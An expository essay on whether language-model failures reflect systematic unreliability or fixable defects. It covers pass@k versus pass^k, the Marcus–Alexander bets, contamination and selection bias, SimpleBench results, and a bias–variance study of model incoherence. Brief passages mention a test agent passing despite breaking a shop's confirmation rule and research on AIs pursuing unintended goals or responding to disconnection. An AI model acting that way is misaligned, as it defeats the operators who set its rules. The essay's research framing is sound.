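# Do repeated failures show that language models are systematically unreliable, or can failures be fixed one by one?

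## Failures, failure modes and reliability

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Companies build chatbots, coding assistants and other products on these models. The strongest models now contribute to research mathematics, including computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, but they sometimes miscount the coffee mugs in a picture. One such picture appears in *Humanity's First Exam* by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), a test made of easy tasks, with the question of how many mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies get it wrong.

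People keep finding examples of this kind, and the next model often no longer fails on many of them. Some people see these failures as separate defects that developers can fix one by one, while others see a general unreliability that remains after individual examples are fixed. Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as a failure, what reliability requires, and what "systematic" adds.

### Why the same question gets different answers

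A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software that runs the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Since each draw is random, the same question can get a different answer on the next run, and one different token near the start can change the rest of a long answer. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token.

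Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. Providers process requests from many users together, in batches whose size changes with the load on the server. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a different batch size can change the results very slightly, which is enough to change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. The company Thinking Machines Lab named this as the main reason for the variation, in an article that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes. Engineers can remove the variation by making the arithmetic independent of the batch size, but this slows the model down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which describes open-source software for running models, reports an average slowdown of about 34%.

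Results vary more between runs when a model works as an agent, using software tools over many steps, because the tools and their timing can differ too. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation with 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. A model's score from a single pass through the test varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. A reported improvement of two or three points may therefore be noise.

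A screenshot of one wrong answer shows that the model failed once, but like a single run of a test, it does not show whether the model fails on that question always or one time in fifty. Removing the randomness from a model's output does not make the model reliable, since it may then give the same wrong answer every time.

### Failure, failure mode and cause

The standard engineering account of failure is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. Failure modes are the different forms these departures take. The paper describes a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the bad internal state that led to the failure.

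A failure is one occasion when a system does not do what people meant it to do. A failure mode is a kind of failure, described well enough that someone could recognise a new instance. A cause is the property of the model, its training or its surroundings that produces a failure mode. One wrong count of the mugs is a failure. "Miscounts objects when only some of them have a given feature" would be a failure mode. The cause might be that the model receives the picture in too coarse a form, or that it relies on how many mugs such pictures usually contain. Nobody can identify the cause from the wrong answer alone, so the definition needs the word "hypothesized". A cause can also be present in a system for years before some input triggers a failure.

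In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply the engineers' methods to AI and list failure modes and causes in separate columns. One failure mode is brittleness, in which performance changes a lot when someone rewords the request. They list reliance on surface cues and fragile prompts among its typical causes. They also describe a failure with no single broken part, in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Whether the model failed depends on where one draws the boundary of the system.

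People can disagree about what counts as a failure. Avižienis and colleagues tie failure to what a system is for, which a written specification may describe badly. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking task that the company's model Opus 4.5 "failed" after it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), an agent can pass even if it breaks the shop's rules by returning an item without first getting the customer's confirmation. This is possible because the grader checks the final state of a database and looks for the required information in the agent's replies.

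### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do on at least some attempts. Reliability is how dependably it does its job across repeated uses under stated conditions. Anthropic distinguishes the two by asking "Can we do this at all?" and "Can we still do this reliably?" about the same task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that a highly capable system can be unreliable, while a less capable one can be highly reliable within its range. For example, a pocket calculator can't prove theorems, but it is reliable enough at arithmetic that people don't check its sums.

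*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines reliability as the ability of a thing to do its job "without failure" for a set length of time under set conditions. It takes this definition from an international standard, along with those of accuracy and robustness. Accuracy is closeness to the true value, and the usual accuracy score on a test is an average over many questions. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances. A model can be reliable on one exact question, answering it correctly on every run, but not robust, because it gets the answer wrong when someone changes the names in the question.

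Consistency is even easier to confuse with reliability. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and score the consistency of the outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 0 when p is one half and 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails. Calibration is different from both consistency and reliability. It measures how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence is well calibrated, but it is not good enough for many jobs.

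Researchers define reliability differently. Rabanser and colleagues include consistency, robustness, calibration and the severity of harm. Kelly and colleagues define it more narrowly as whether a model consistently produces correct outputs. Whether a writer says models have become more reliable can depend on which definition they use.

### What a claim about reliability needs

Pan and colleagues argue that a claim about reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a stated operating envelope, and documented evidence. The envelope is the set of conditions to which the claim applies: who uses the system, what inputs it receives, which tools it depends on, and how far conditions may drift or users may try to break it.

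Anyone who claims that a model reads invoices reliably has to define failure, including whether a right total in the wrong currency counts and how to treat a reply that the model cannot read the page. Pan and colleagues would count that reply as a success if the page gave too little support for an answer. They would count a correct total based on invalid reasoning as a failure, which is stricter than most tests. The claim also needs an envelope, the conditions under which it applies, such as scanned invoices in English from known suppliers, with no one trying to deceive the system. The evidence has to come from testing before release and monitoring in use, both on the configuration the customer runs. When the model, the prompt or a tool changes, the evidence is out of date and someone has to repeat the affected tests.

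The condition applies equally to claims of *un*reliability. A striking wrong answer is evidence of a failure, but usually not of how wide a range of tasks the complaint covers or how often the model goes wrong within it. A high average on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) doesn't meet the condition either. Pan and colleagues argue that it measures capability and does not establish that the system will perform correctly each time someone uses it.

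### Two ways to count success over several attempts

Researchers measure capability with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and reliability with pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts succeed. Pass@k comes from code generation, where a program can run the tests on each attempt and keep one that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for jobs such as customer service, where every customer needs the right result.

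If a model's attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k succeed (pass^k) is p^k. When p is 90%, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass^4 is 65.6%.

| Success rate per attempt | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.75% | 6.25% |
| 75% | 99.6% | 31.6% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |
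| 99% | above 99.99% | 96.1% |

Anthropic writes that by ten attempts, pass@k (the chance that at least one attempt succeeds) approaches 100% while pass^k (the chance that all of them succeed) falls to 0%. That is about right for middling success rates. But at 99% per attempt, pass^10 is still about 90%, so requiring many successes in a row does not by itself make pass^k low.

Researchers have to estimate p from a limited number of runs, and putting the observed success rate straight into the formulas gives biased results. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k. The same reasoning implies that it overestimates pass^k, which makes the model look more reliable than it is. Counting combinations avoids this bias. If c of a task's n runs succeed, the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number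 of ways to choose k runs out of n. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). With nine successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^4 is 126/210, or 60%, while the shortcut gives 65.6%.

Both measures are averages over the tasks in a test, and neither can be calculated from the test's overall accuracy. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half has an accuracy of 50%, and so does a model with a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt. The first model has a pass^4 and a pass@4 of 50%, while the second has a pass^4 of 6.25% and a pass@4 of 93.75%. Rabanser and colleagues likewise say that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate.

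Real models fail consistently on some tasks and intermittently on others. In *E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that carry out multi-step tasks in software products, the best model, Kimi-K3, succeeded on 73.8% of attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved about 98% of tasks at least once in three attempts (pass@3) and about 40% on all three (pass^3). The actual figures were 87.6% and 58.8%, so it failed about 12% of tasks on all three attempts and had mixed results on about 29%. The test gives no credit for a partly finished task, and a more lenient grader might well have found fewer mixed results.

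The pass^k metric covers only repeated attempts at the same task. In τ-bench, the simulated customer's wording varies from run to run, but the underlying request stays the same. A high pass^k therefore doesn't show how the model would handle a variant, meaning a task that needs the same skill but has been changed in wording, numbers or objects.

### Two views of the same record

On the piecemeal view, failures are separate defects. Each has its own cause, such as a gap in the training data or a weakness in how the model processes images. Developers can fix it, or it will disappear in the next, better model. New examples keep appearing because people look for whatever still fails, and they have to look harder each time. Supporters of this view can point to SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 everyday-reasoning and trick questions. Its makers used to state that ordinary people outscored every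 model they had tested, but they have since crossed that statement out.

On the systematic-gap view, recurring failures show that language models are generally unreliable, and fixing individual examples does not change this because others take their place. The main problem is that a user who has watched a model succeed still cannot tell which nearby task it will get wrong. Rabanser and colleagues similarly object that researchers treat problems such as sensitivity to wording as "isolated phenomena rather than symptoms of a unified reliability deficit".

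The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander had a version of this disagreement in 2022. Few people hold either view without qualification.

### What "systematic" can mean

People who call failures systematic may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

People who call a failure systematic may mean that the model fails again when asked the same question. Rerunning the question is enough to check this. But a failure that repeats can still be isolated, like a misprint that appears in every copy of a textbook and can be removed with one correction.

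Or they may mean that many failures share a cause. If a model loses fine detail when it processes a picture, it might miscount mugs, misread signs and mistake the time on a clock, each on only some runs. Changing the suspected cause and checking whether the other failures also go away is a better test of this than finding wrong answers that look alike, which are weak evidence for a shared cause. Even a proven common cause would not by itself settle the dispute, because developers might be able to remove it and fix many failures at once, or it might lie in the way all such models work, in which case patching individual examples would not remove it.

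The remaining claim is that success on one task gives no assurance about similar tasks. Researchers have to test variants to check this, and the answer will usually be a matter of degree. The claim doesn't require a common cause, since many small, unrelated defects scattered across the whole range of tasks would leave a user just as unsure. Repeated failures don't imply the claim either. A model that always fails on handwriting and never on print fails systematically in the sense that its failure repeats, but its users can learn which inputs it fails on and avoid them. If ten reruns of the mug question all ended in the wrong number, they would be good evidence that this failure repeats, but almost no evidence about whether the same model can count the chairs in the next picture.

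## Does a steady supply of new failures show unreliability?

Ten wrong answers to the mug question are weak evidence about chairs, but critics of language models have many more questions to point to. Since 2020 they have kept finding easy tasks that the newest models get wrong. The systematic-gap view draws on this record, and its supporters usually reason like this:

1. People find new failures in every model with little searching.
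2. The new failures fall into the same broad categories as the old ones, such as reasoning about physical objects.
3. The best explanation is that all these models lack something, for example an internal model of how the world works.
4. Repairing particular examples does not supply what is missing, so new failures will keep appearing.

In *The Core Problem with Large Language Models* (Mind Matters, January 2026), the economist Gary Smith wrote that failures are "not incidental, easily fixable glitches". He had published many examples, including a rotated tic-tac-toe grid and a possum whose body parts a model had to label, and some readers objected that nobody needs help with either. Smith replied that the examples demonstrate a general weakness. He argued that models find statistical patterns in words without knowing how the words relate to the world, and that experts who train a model to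 answer better cannot anticipate every prompt.

That last point holds only if training on some prompts does little to improve responses to prompts nobody anticipated. Smith also starts with how the models work and uses that to explain their failures. His examples, such as an airline chatbot's false account of a fare policy and court filings that cited nonexistent cases, illustrate his explanation but don't test it against others.

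On the view that failures can be fixed one by one, the record is evidence against systematic unreliability. Later models solve each published example, usually within a model or two, so the examples never showed a lasting limit.

Both sides can accept that new failures keep turning up and that later models solve the old ones. Both can happen whether or not the models fail less often overall. Suppose one company's successive models fail on 20%, 10% and 5% of easy questions. Another company's models always fail on 20%, but it trains each new model on the failures that people posted about the last one. At both companies, the next model gets many of the posted examples right. A critic who tries 100 new questions on each company's third model still finds failures, about five at the first company and about 20 at the second. Someone who sees only three of these failures from each company cannot tell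 the companies apart without knowing how many questions the critic tried.

### Marcus, Davis and Alexander

Gary Marcus tested OpenAI's GPT-2 in January 2020 by giving it the start of passages to continue. GPT-2 gave the total as five after a sentence about putting two trophies on a table and adding another. In another continuation, a person who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English. Marcus concluded that the model's knowledge was superficial and unreliable, and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

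OpenAI released the much larger GPT-3 a few months later. In August 2020 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a new list of failures in *MIT Technology Review*. In one of their stories, a thirsty person with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." In another, a dinner party host has to get a table through a doorway that is too narrow, and GPT-3 had the host cut the door in half with a table saw.

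In June 2022, Scott Alexander retested both lists on OpenAI's latest version of GPT-3 at the time, as described in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. The newer model got between five and seven of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly one marked. He gave it 4.5 out of six on the prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. It correctly counted three trophies, suggested taking the legs off the table, and continued the juice story without the drinker dying. Alexander described a cycle in which a critic says that some trivial task requires true intelligence, a bigger model of the same type does the task, and the critic finds a slightly less trivial one. He wrote that people might still have some kind of intelligence that GPT models lack, but that none of Marcus's examples had been about it.

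He conceded more than his opponents often notice. If people still used ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, he could complain that saying "Hello" an hour into a conversation makes it start over. Its makers could fix that within a year and still have a chatbot with nothing like human intelligence. Fixing a failure therefore doesn't prove that a system has gained a general ability it lacked, though that failure no longer counts as evidence that the ability is missing.

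Some of the scores depended on what counts as a failure. One prompt describes someone who leaves their keys at a pub and goes home, then breaks off at "My keys are now". The newer model placed them in a purse. Alexander marked this wrong but thought it a fair continuation, since people who write "now" usually mean that something has moved. When he rephrased the prompt as a plain question, the model placed the keys on the table in the bar. He attributed the first answer to unclear wording. A supporter of the systematic-gap view could reply that users can't know which wording will work.

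In another prompt, a defence lawyer with stained trousers considers going to court in a bathing suit. In the newer model's continuation, the lawyer wears it, though the text includes a statement that it is not normal court attire. Alexander gave this half a point, while Marcus counted it among the failures that had persisted.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus replied that Alexander had retested strings of words, when the dispute was about categories of failure. Marcus and Davis had sorted GPT-3's failures into biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, keeping track of objects and people, and non sequiturs. Marcus agreed that the models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But he saw no reason to think they had acquired a cognitive model of the world, which he believed they lacked.

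New failures were still easy to find. Researchers had recently discovered that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved GPT-3's scores on some reasoning tests. In the first question Davis tried with this phrase, a cow had died yesterday, and GPT-3 was asked when it would be alive again. GPT-3 wrote that someone would have to bury the cow and that a new cow would have to be born, and answered nine months.

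Marcus offered to bet Alexander that he and Davis, given unrestricted access to the upcoming GPT-4, would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. He conceded that GPT-4 might make fewer glaring errors per attempt, and that it might take three paragraphs instead of one to make it fail.

These allowances weaken the argument from categories. "Physical reasoning" is so broad that any imperfect system, including a person, will sometimes fail at it. A model that gets half of such questions wrong and a model that gets one in a thousand wrong will both produce failures in the category. If the number of glaring errors per attempt falls far enough, the claim that people find failures with little searching becomes false, even though every category still has fresh examples. Marcus wrote that there had been improvement but "zero qualitative change". The examples alone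 can't show a lack of qualitative change, because they could come from a model with a poor grasp of physics or from one with a good grasp and occasional lapses.

### Retesting only the failures

Davis had a different objection, which Marcus added at the end of his reply. Alexander had retested only prompts that the old model got wrong, so he could not have detected regressions, which are tasks that an earlier version gets right and a later one gets wrong.

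This can make a model that has not changed at all seem much better. Suppose a model passes each of 100 prompts 70% of the time, and a critic runs each prompt once. About 30 fail, and the critic publishes them. A year later someone reruns all 100 on the same model, with these results on average:

| | Passes the second time | Fails the second time |
|---|---|---|
| 70 prompts that passed the first time | 49 | 21 |
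| 30 prompts that failed the first time | 21 | 9 |

The model passes 70 prompts in each run. But a tester who reruns only the 30 published failures finds that 21 of them now pass, and reports that the model has solved 70% of its known problems. Nobody reruns the earlier successes, so nobody notices that 21 of them now fail.

The size of the false improvement depends on how many of the failures are intermittent. If the model always passes 60 of the prompts, always fails 20, and passes the remaining 20 half the time, it again fails about 30 on the first run, but only about five of those 30 pass on a retest. A model that gives the same answer every time shows no false improvement.

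Alexander's score of 4.5 out of six is about what an unchanged model would get if it passed 75% of prompts like these, and he ran too few prompts to rule this out. Davis compared the earlier GPT-3 with the newer version on the full set of questions from the *Technology Review* article. He found a smaller difference than Alexander's marks suggest. The newer version gave fewer outright wacky answers and corrected some old ones, but it did worse on others. Marcus thought that the success on six questions might have been a fluke.

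Chance is a poor explanation for the improvement since GPT-2, however, and Marcus did not propose it; he accepted that GPT-3 was better. A fair retest would run both models several times on the whole original list, including the prompts that the old model passed, and would add new prompts of the same kind. Alexander did part of this in 2022, when he tried a similar example alongside each of Marcus's GPT-2 prompts. He wanted to check whether OpenAI had added the published ones by hand, and concluded that it had not.

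### The image bet

A reader using the name Vitor objected to Alexander's optimism about programs that draw pictures from a description. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 had just come out, and it was bad at compositionality, which means combining parts in the way a description specifies. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought this showed that the program lacked an internal model of the world, and that scaling up would not fix the problem.

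They bet $100 in June 2022 on how the best image model would do on 1 June 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) gives the terms. The model would get prompts for five scenes:

- a stained-glass picture of a library, where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven holds a key in its mouth
- an oil painting set in a factory, where a man looks at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
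- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

It would draw ten pictures for each of the five prompts. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one picture was right in every detail. If the two disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

Alexander declared victory after three months, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022). He judged that Google's Imagen had succeeded on three of the five prompts, those with the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen's rules did not allow pictures of people, so he had replaced the people with robots. Many readers disagreed with his marking. Surge AI, which employs people to judge AI output, showed the pictures to ten of its raters. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. They split evenly on the llama,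 because the object at its rear might have been a globe, and none thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim, and the bet continued.

| Date | Best model tested | Prompts passed | Who marked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
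| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

The result counts against Vitor's claim that models of this kind could not learn to draw such scenes. Alexander wrote in 2022 that a few months of research would probably be enough, but by the raters' stricter standard the models took between two and three years.

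The bet tested capability much more than reliability, though. One correct picture in ten was enough, so each prompt was a test of pass@10. A model that draws a scene correctly only 10% of the time has a 65% chance of getting at least one right in ten attempts. If all five prompts were equally hard for it, it would win the bet about 77% of the time, even though it would get nine pictures out of ten wrong. Google's Parti, another of the models Alexander tried in 2022, scored two out of five and drew a third scene correctly in its eleventh picture.

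GPT-4o did much better than the terms required, drawing all five scenes correctly on the first try, according to Astral Codex Ten. A model that succeeded only 10% of the time would do that once in 100,000 attempts. But five successes are a small sample, and a model that drew 55% of such pictures correctly would still get five in a row about one time in twenty.

Alexander also asked GPT-4o to draw a harder scene, in which a fox wearing lipstick holds a red basketball under its arm and reads a newspaper with a given headline, while a raven on its shoulder holds a key. GPT-4o didn't get it quite right. Alexander compared the model to a person trying to hold a long description in memory after hearing it once. He expected models to overcome this by drawing one part at a time and checking the description as they went, but said he couldn't prove it.

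### Contamination

In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet. But he denied that the win showed AI had mastered compositionality, which Alexander's opening sentence had implied. Three years earlier, Alexander had been more careful, writing that he did not want to claim Imagen had fully mastered it.

One of Marcus's reasons was contamination, the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. The five prompts had been public for three years, so anyone training an image model could have collected discussions of them along with other data from the internet. A company that wanted to fix a known weakness could also pay people to produce many similar pictures. Success on the five prompts would then not show how well the model does on others. Marcus had raised the same possibility about the GPT-3 examples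 in 2022, when he noted that OpenAI kept its training data secret.

Marcus backed this up with new prompts. In one, he asked GPT-4o to draw a stage with five figures in a set order: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor holding a bicycle with no wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the man had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. GPT-4o also misread its own picture when Marcus asked it to find the mistakes.

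If contamination explains a model's successes, the model should do well on published prompts and badly on unpublished ones that are equally hard. Marcus's comparison doesn't test this, because his stage scene is harder than any prompt in the bet. It has five figures in a fixed order, and most of them don't look the way such things normally do. GPT-4o might have failed because the scene was new or because it was difficult.

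He also reported some evidence against simple memorisation. GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub where a scientist held a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it, a scene much closer in difficulty to those in the bet. Training on many similar scenes could still explain this success, but contamination would then be hard to distinguish from learning the skill. To separate the two better, researchers could write pairs of prompts with the same number of objects and relations, publish one prompt from each pair, and compare later models' results on the published and unpublished prompts.

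Marcus also objected that success on some tasks does not imply mastery of all tasks of that kind. He is right, but a handful of failures does not show how widely a model fails, either.

### Examples chosen because a model failed

Critics publish the prompts that a model gets wrong and rarely mention the ones it gets right. A person who tries 200 easy questions on a model that answers 99% of them correctly has an 87% chance of finding at least one failure. Thousands of people testing such a model will find new failures every day. New failures would stop appearing only if the model almost never failed, so a steady supply of them is compatible with very different levels of reliability.

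To tell those levels apart, readers need to know how many attempts were made to find the failures. In 2020 Marcus and Davis reported all of the roughly 150 examples they had tried on GPT-3, including the ones it got right, so readers could see what share of them failed. In 2025 Marcus wrote that he had found half a dozen clear counterexamples in less than an hour, but he did not say how many prompts he had tried. Six failures in 20 prompts would be a failure rate of 30%, while six in 120 would be 5%.

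Even a complete count of failures covers only the prompts that the critic chose to try. Marcus looked for scenes with unusual combinations of parts because he expected GPT-4o to have trouble with them. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it overstates how often the model fails on ordinary requests. Test designers deliberately choose prompts this way too. Kelly and colleagues picked prompts for *Humanity's First Exam* partly because it would be surprising for a leading model to fail them. Choosing tasks that are easy for people and hard for models also biases any comparison in favor of people, just as a test of long multiplication would bias it in favor of models.

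Critics also change the prompts they use. In 2022, DALL-E 2 had trouble with a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid beside it. By 2025, Marcus was using a stage with five odd characters. If the simplest prompt that the best model reliably fails becomes more elaborate every year, the models are improving even though critics never run out of examples. This favours the piecemeal view, but only to the extent that critics needed the harder prompts. A critic might choose an elaborate scene because it makes a better picture, even though the model would also have failed on a plain one.

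### The record by late 2026

A fixed set of questions avoids some of these problems. In 2024, Philip wrote in *Simple Bench* that English speakers could score above 90% on his new test of everyday reasoning, while the leading models scored under 50%. He kept the questions private to prevent contamination, though the test's makers have released a small part for people to try. The test now has 213 questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five runs.

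Models have improved greatly on SimpleBench. On the November 2025 leaderboard, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 17.8%, barely above the 16.7% expected from random guessing. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 41.7%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%. Doroshenko's newsletter on new benchmark leaders listed Anthropic's Claude Fable first in June 2026, with 81.9%. In a snapshot of the leaderboard from 8 September 2026, published by the browser company Tabbit, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.6%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5% and GPT-6 Astra 83.6%.

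The human score of 83.7% comes from nine people who each answered 25 questions. Even if all 225 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way, and differences between the nine people make it wider. The best models have caught up with ordinary people on these questions, but the sample is too small to show whether they are clearly ahead.

Davis's objection does not apply to this improvement because every model answers the whole test, so new failures lower a model's score. A model's average can still rise while it gets worse on some questions. Some newer models scored lower overall. GPT-5.1 got 53.2%, against 56.7% for GPT-5, and Claude 4 Sonnet got 45.5%, against 46.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Noise might explain these small differences, but a new version is not necessarily better at everything.

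The SimpleBench record refutes a strong version of the systematic-gap view, which holds that better models of the same general kind cannot do everyday reasoning. It does not rule out a weaker version, because Claude Fable 5.1 still gets about one answer in seven wrong, and users cannot predict from its average score which questions it will miss. A high score on a fixed test also does not show how easily someone could write 200 new questions that the same models fail.

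The cycle that Alexander described in 2022 repeated in little more than a year with another piece of Marcus's evidence. In 2025 Marcus cited poor scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles by François Chollet and colleagues. The post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* describes models overtaking the human score. It also points out that the often-quoted human score of 100% means only that, for each task, at least two people had at least partly solved it. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the next version, ARC-AGI-3.

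By November 2026, Marcus was writing more about money than about failed prompts. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) argues that the AI industry's finances are deteriorating. Marcus repeats that language models lack reliability and remain poor at following instructions, and supports this with studies that found little return on companies' spending and with cases of companies rehiring staff they had replaced with AI. This evidence is indirect, because a company's returns also depend on what the tool costs, how well staff use it, and how much it costs to catch mistakes. Marcus grants that there is an argument that things are improving, but replies that they may not improve fast enough to justify the investment. Someone who holds the piecemeal view could accept that reply, since it concerns the rate of progress.

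### What would count against each view

Both the piecemeal view and the systematic-gap view predict that new models will give some wrong answers and that more known failures will be fixed, so neither result counts against either view. The views make different predictions about tasks that nobody has published yet.

The view that failures can be fixed one by one implies that each new model should fail less often than the last on new easy tasks. Evidence would count against this view if newer models still solved the published examples but failed just as often as earlier ones on new tasks of the same kind and difficulty. Evidence would also count against it if retests of complete lists found regressions about as often as repairs.

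The systematic-gap view predicts that new failures will stay easy to find in the old categories, even if models now get the old examples right. To test this, people could write a large set of simple physical, social and practical questions without first checking which ones models get wrong. If models answered nearly all of them correctly, on every attempt and in every rewording, that would count against the view. The evidence against it would be stronger if critics who searched hard also needed many more attempts to find each failure than they did a few years earlier.

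Marcus predicted in 2025 that counterexamples to compositionality, clear enough for a teenager to see, would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limits inherent in language models. The forecast does not define "easy". His own experience in 2025 suggests a standard of half a dozen clear failures in under an hour, but the number of attempts possible in an hour depends on how fast the model draws. It would be fairer to fix the number of attempts and publish every picture. Even then, six failures would confirm that failures are easy to find but would not confirm his explanation, since a model could fail that often for several unrelated reasons.

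## Repeatable errors, random errors and errors on close variants

The share of attempts that failed does not show how the failures are spread, even when a critic fixes the number of attempts and publishes every result. Suppose three models each get 90% on a test of 100 tasks. One always fails the same ten tasks. Another has a one-in-ten chance of failing any task each time it tries.

The third model's weakness only appears when someone writes ten versions of each task, with different names, numbers or wording. For every task, it always gets the same nine versions right and always fails the other one. On a test with one randomly chosen version of each task, it also scores about 90%.

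| | Fails the same ten tasks | Fails at random | Fails one version of every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| pass@4, same wording | 90% | 99.99% | 90% |
| pass^4, same wording | 90% | 65.6% | 90% |
| Tasks right in all ten versions, one try each | 90% | 34.9% | 0% |

Rerunning the test exposes only the model with random errors. The other two models give the same answers every time, so telling them apart requires testing them on other versions of the tasks.

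A model that always fails the same ten tasks best supports the view that failures can be fixed one by one. Retrying the tasks doesn't help, but the model's developers can list the ten failures, reproduce each one, and train the missing skills or supply a tool.

For the model that fails at random, a list of the ten tasks it fails in one run is of little use, because on average it fails only one of them again in the next. Retrying works well, though. If a program can check the answers, four attempts are almost always enough to get a correct one. If not, users can take the majority answer, which is right at least 97.2% of the time with three attempts and 99.1% with five, as long as the attempts are independent.

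The model that fails one version of every task is the hardest to repair from examples. Each failure looks like a separate defect because it repeats, but if a test finds ten of these failures and developers correct them, about 90 remain. The developers would have to train the model on many versions of each task and then test it on new versions.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Statisticians separate the part of an error that repeats, called bias, from the part that changes between runs, called variance. Score each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and measure the error as the squared distance from 1. If a model solves a task with probability p, its average error is 1 − p, which splits into

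(1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

where (1 − p)² is the squared bias and p(1 − p) is the variance.

The model that always fails the same ten tasks has an average error of 0.1, all of it bias. The model that fails at random has the same average error, but 0.01 of it is bias and 0.09 is variance. For the model that fails one version of every task, all the error is bias if each run repeats the same wording, but 90% of it is variance if each run uses a different version.

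In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this split to study whether advanced AI is likely to fail by consistently pursuing a goal its makers did not intend, or by acting inconsistently and pursuing no goal at all. The phrase "hot mess" comes from co-author Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who pointed out that humans are intelligent but often inconsistent and self-defeating.

Their measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if every error repeats and 1 if none does. In the example above, it is 0 for the model that always fails the same ten tasks and 0.9 for the one that fails at random.

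Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models of different sizes. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), fixed software problems from SWE-bench, and answered questions about AI safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variance comes from changes in the input.

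For software problems, they scored each of a program's tests as passed or failed, as in the formula above. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to the options. Bias was the distance between the correct answer and the model's average answer, and variance was the average distance between that average and the individual answers. A model that picks a different wrong option each time therefore has variance even if it is never right, which right-or-wrong scoring would not show.

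### Reasoning length and model size

Hägele and colleagues found that incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, was higher on questions that models reasoned about for longer. These questions were also harder, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much more incoherent, although their accuracy was similar. This rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency, since an attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong.

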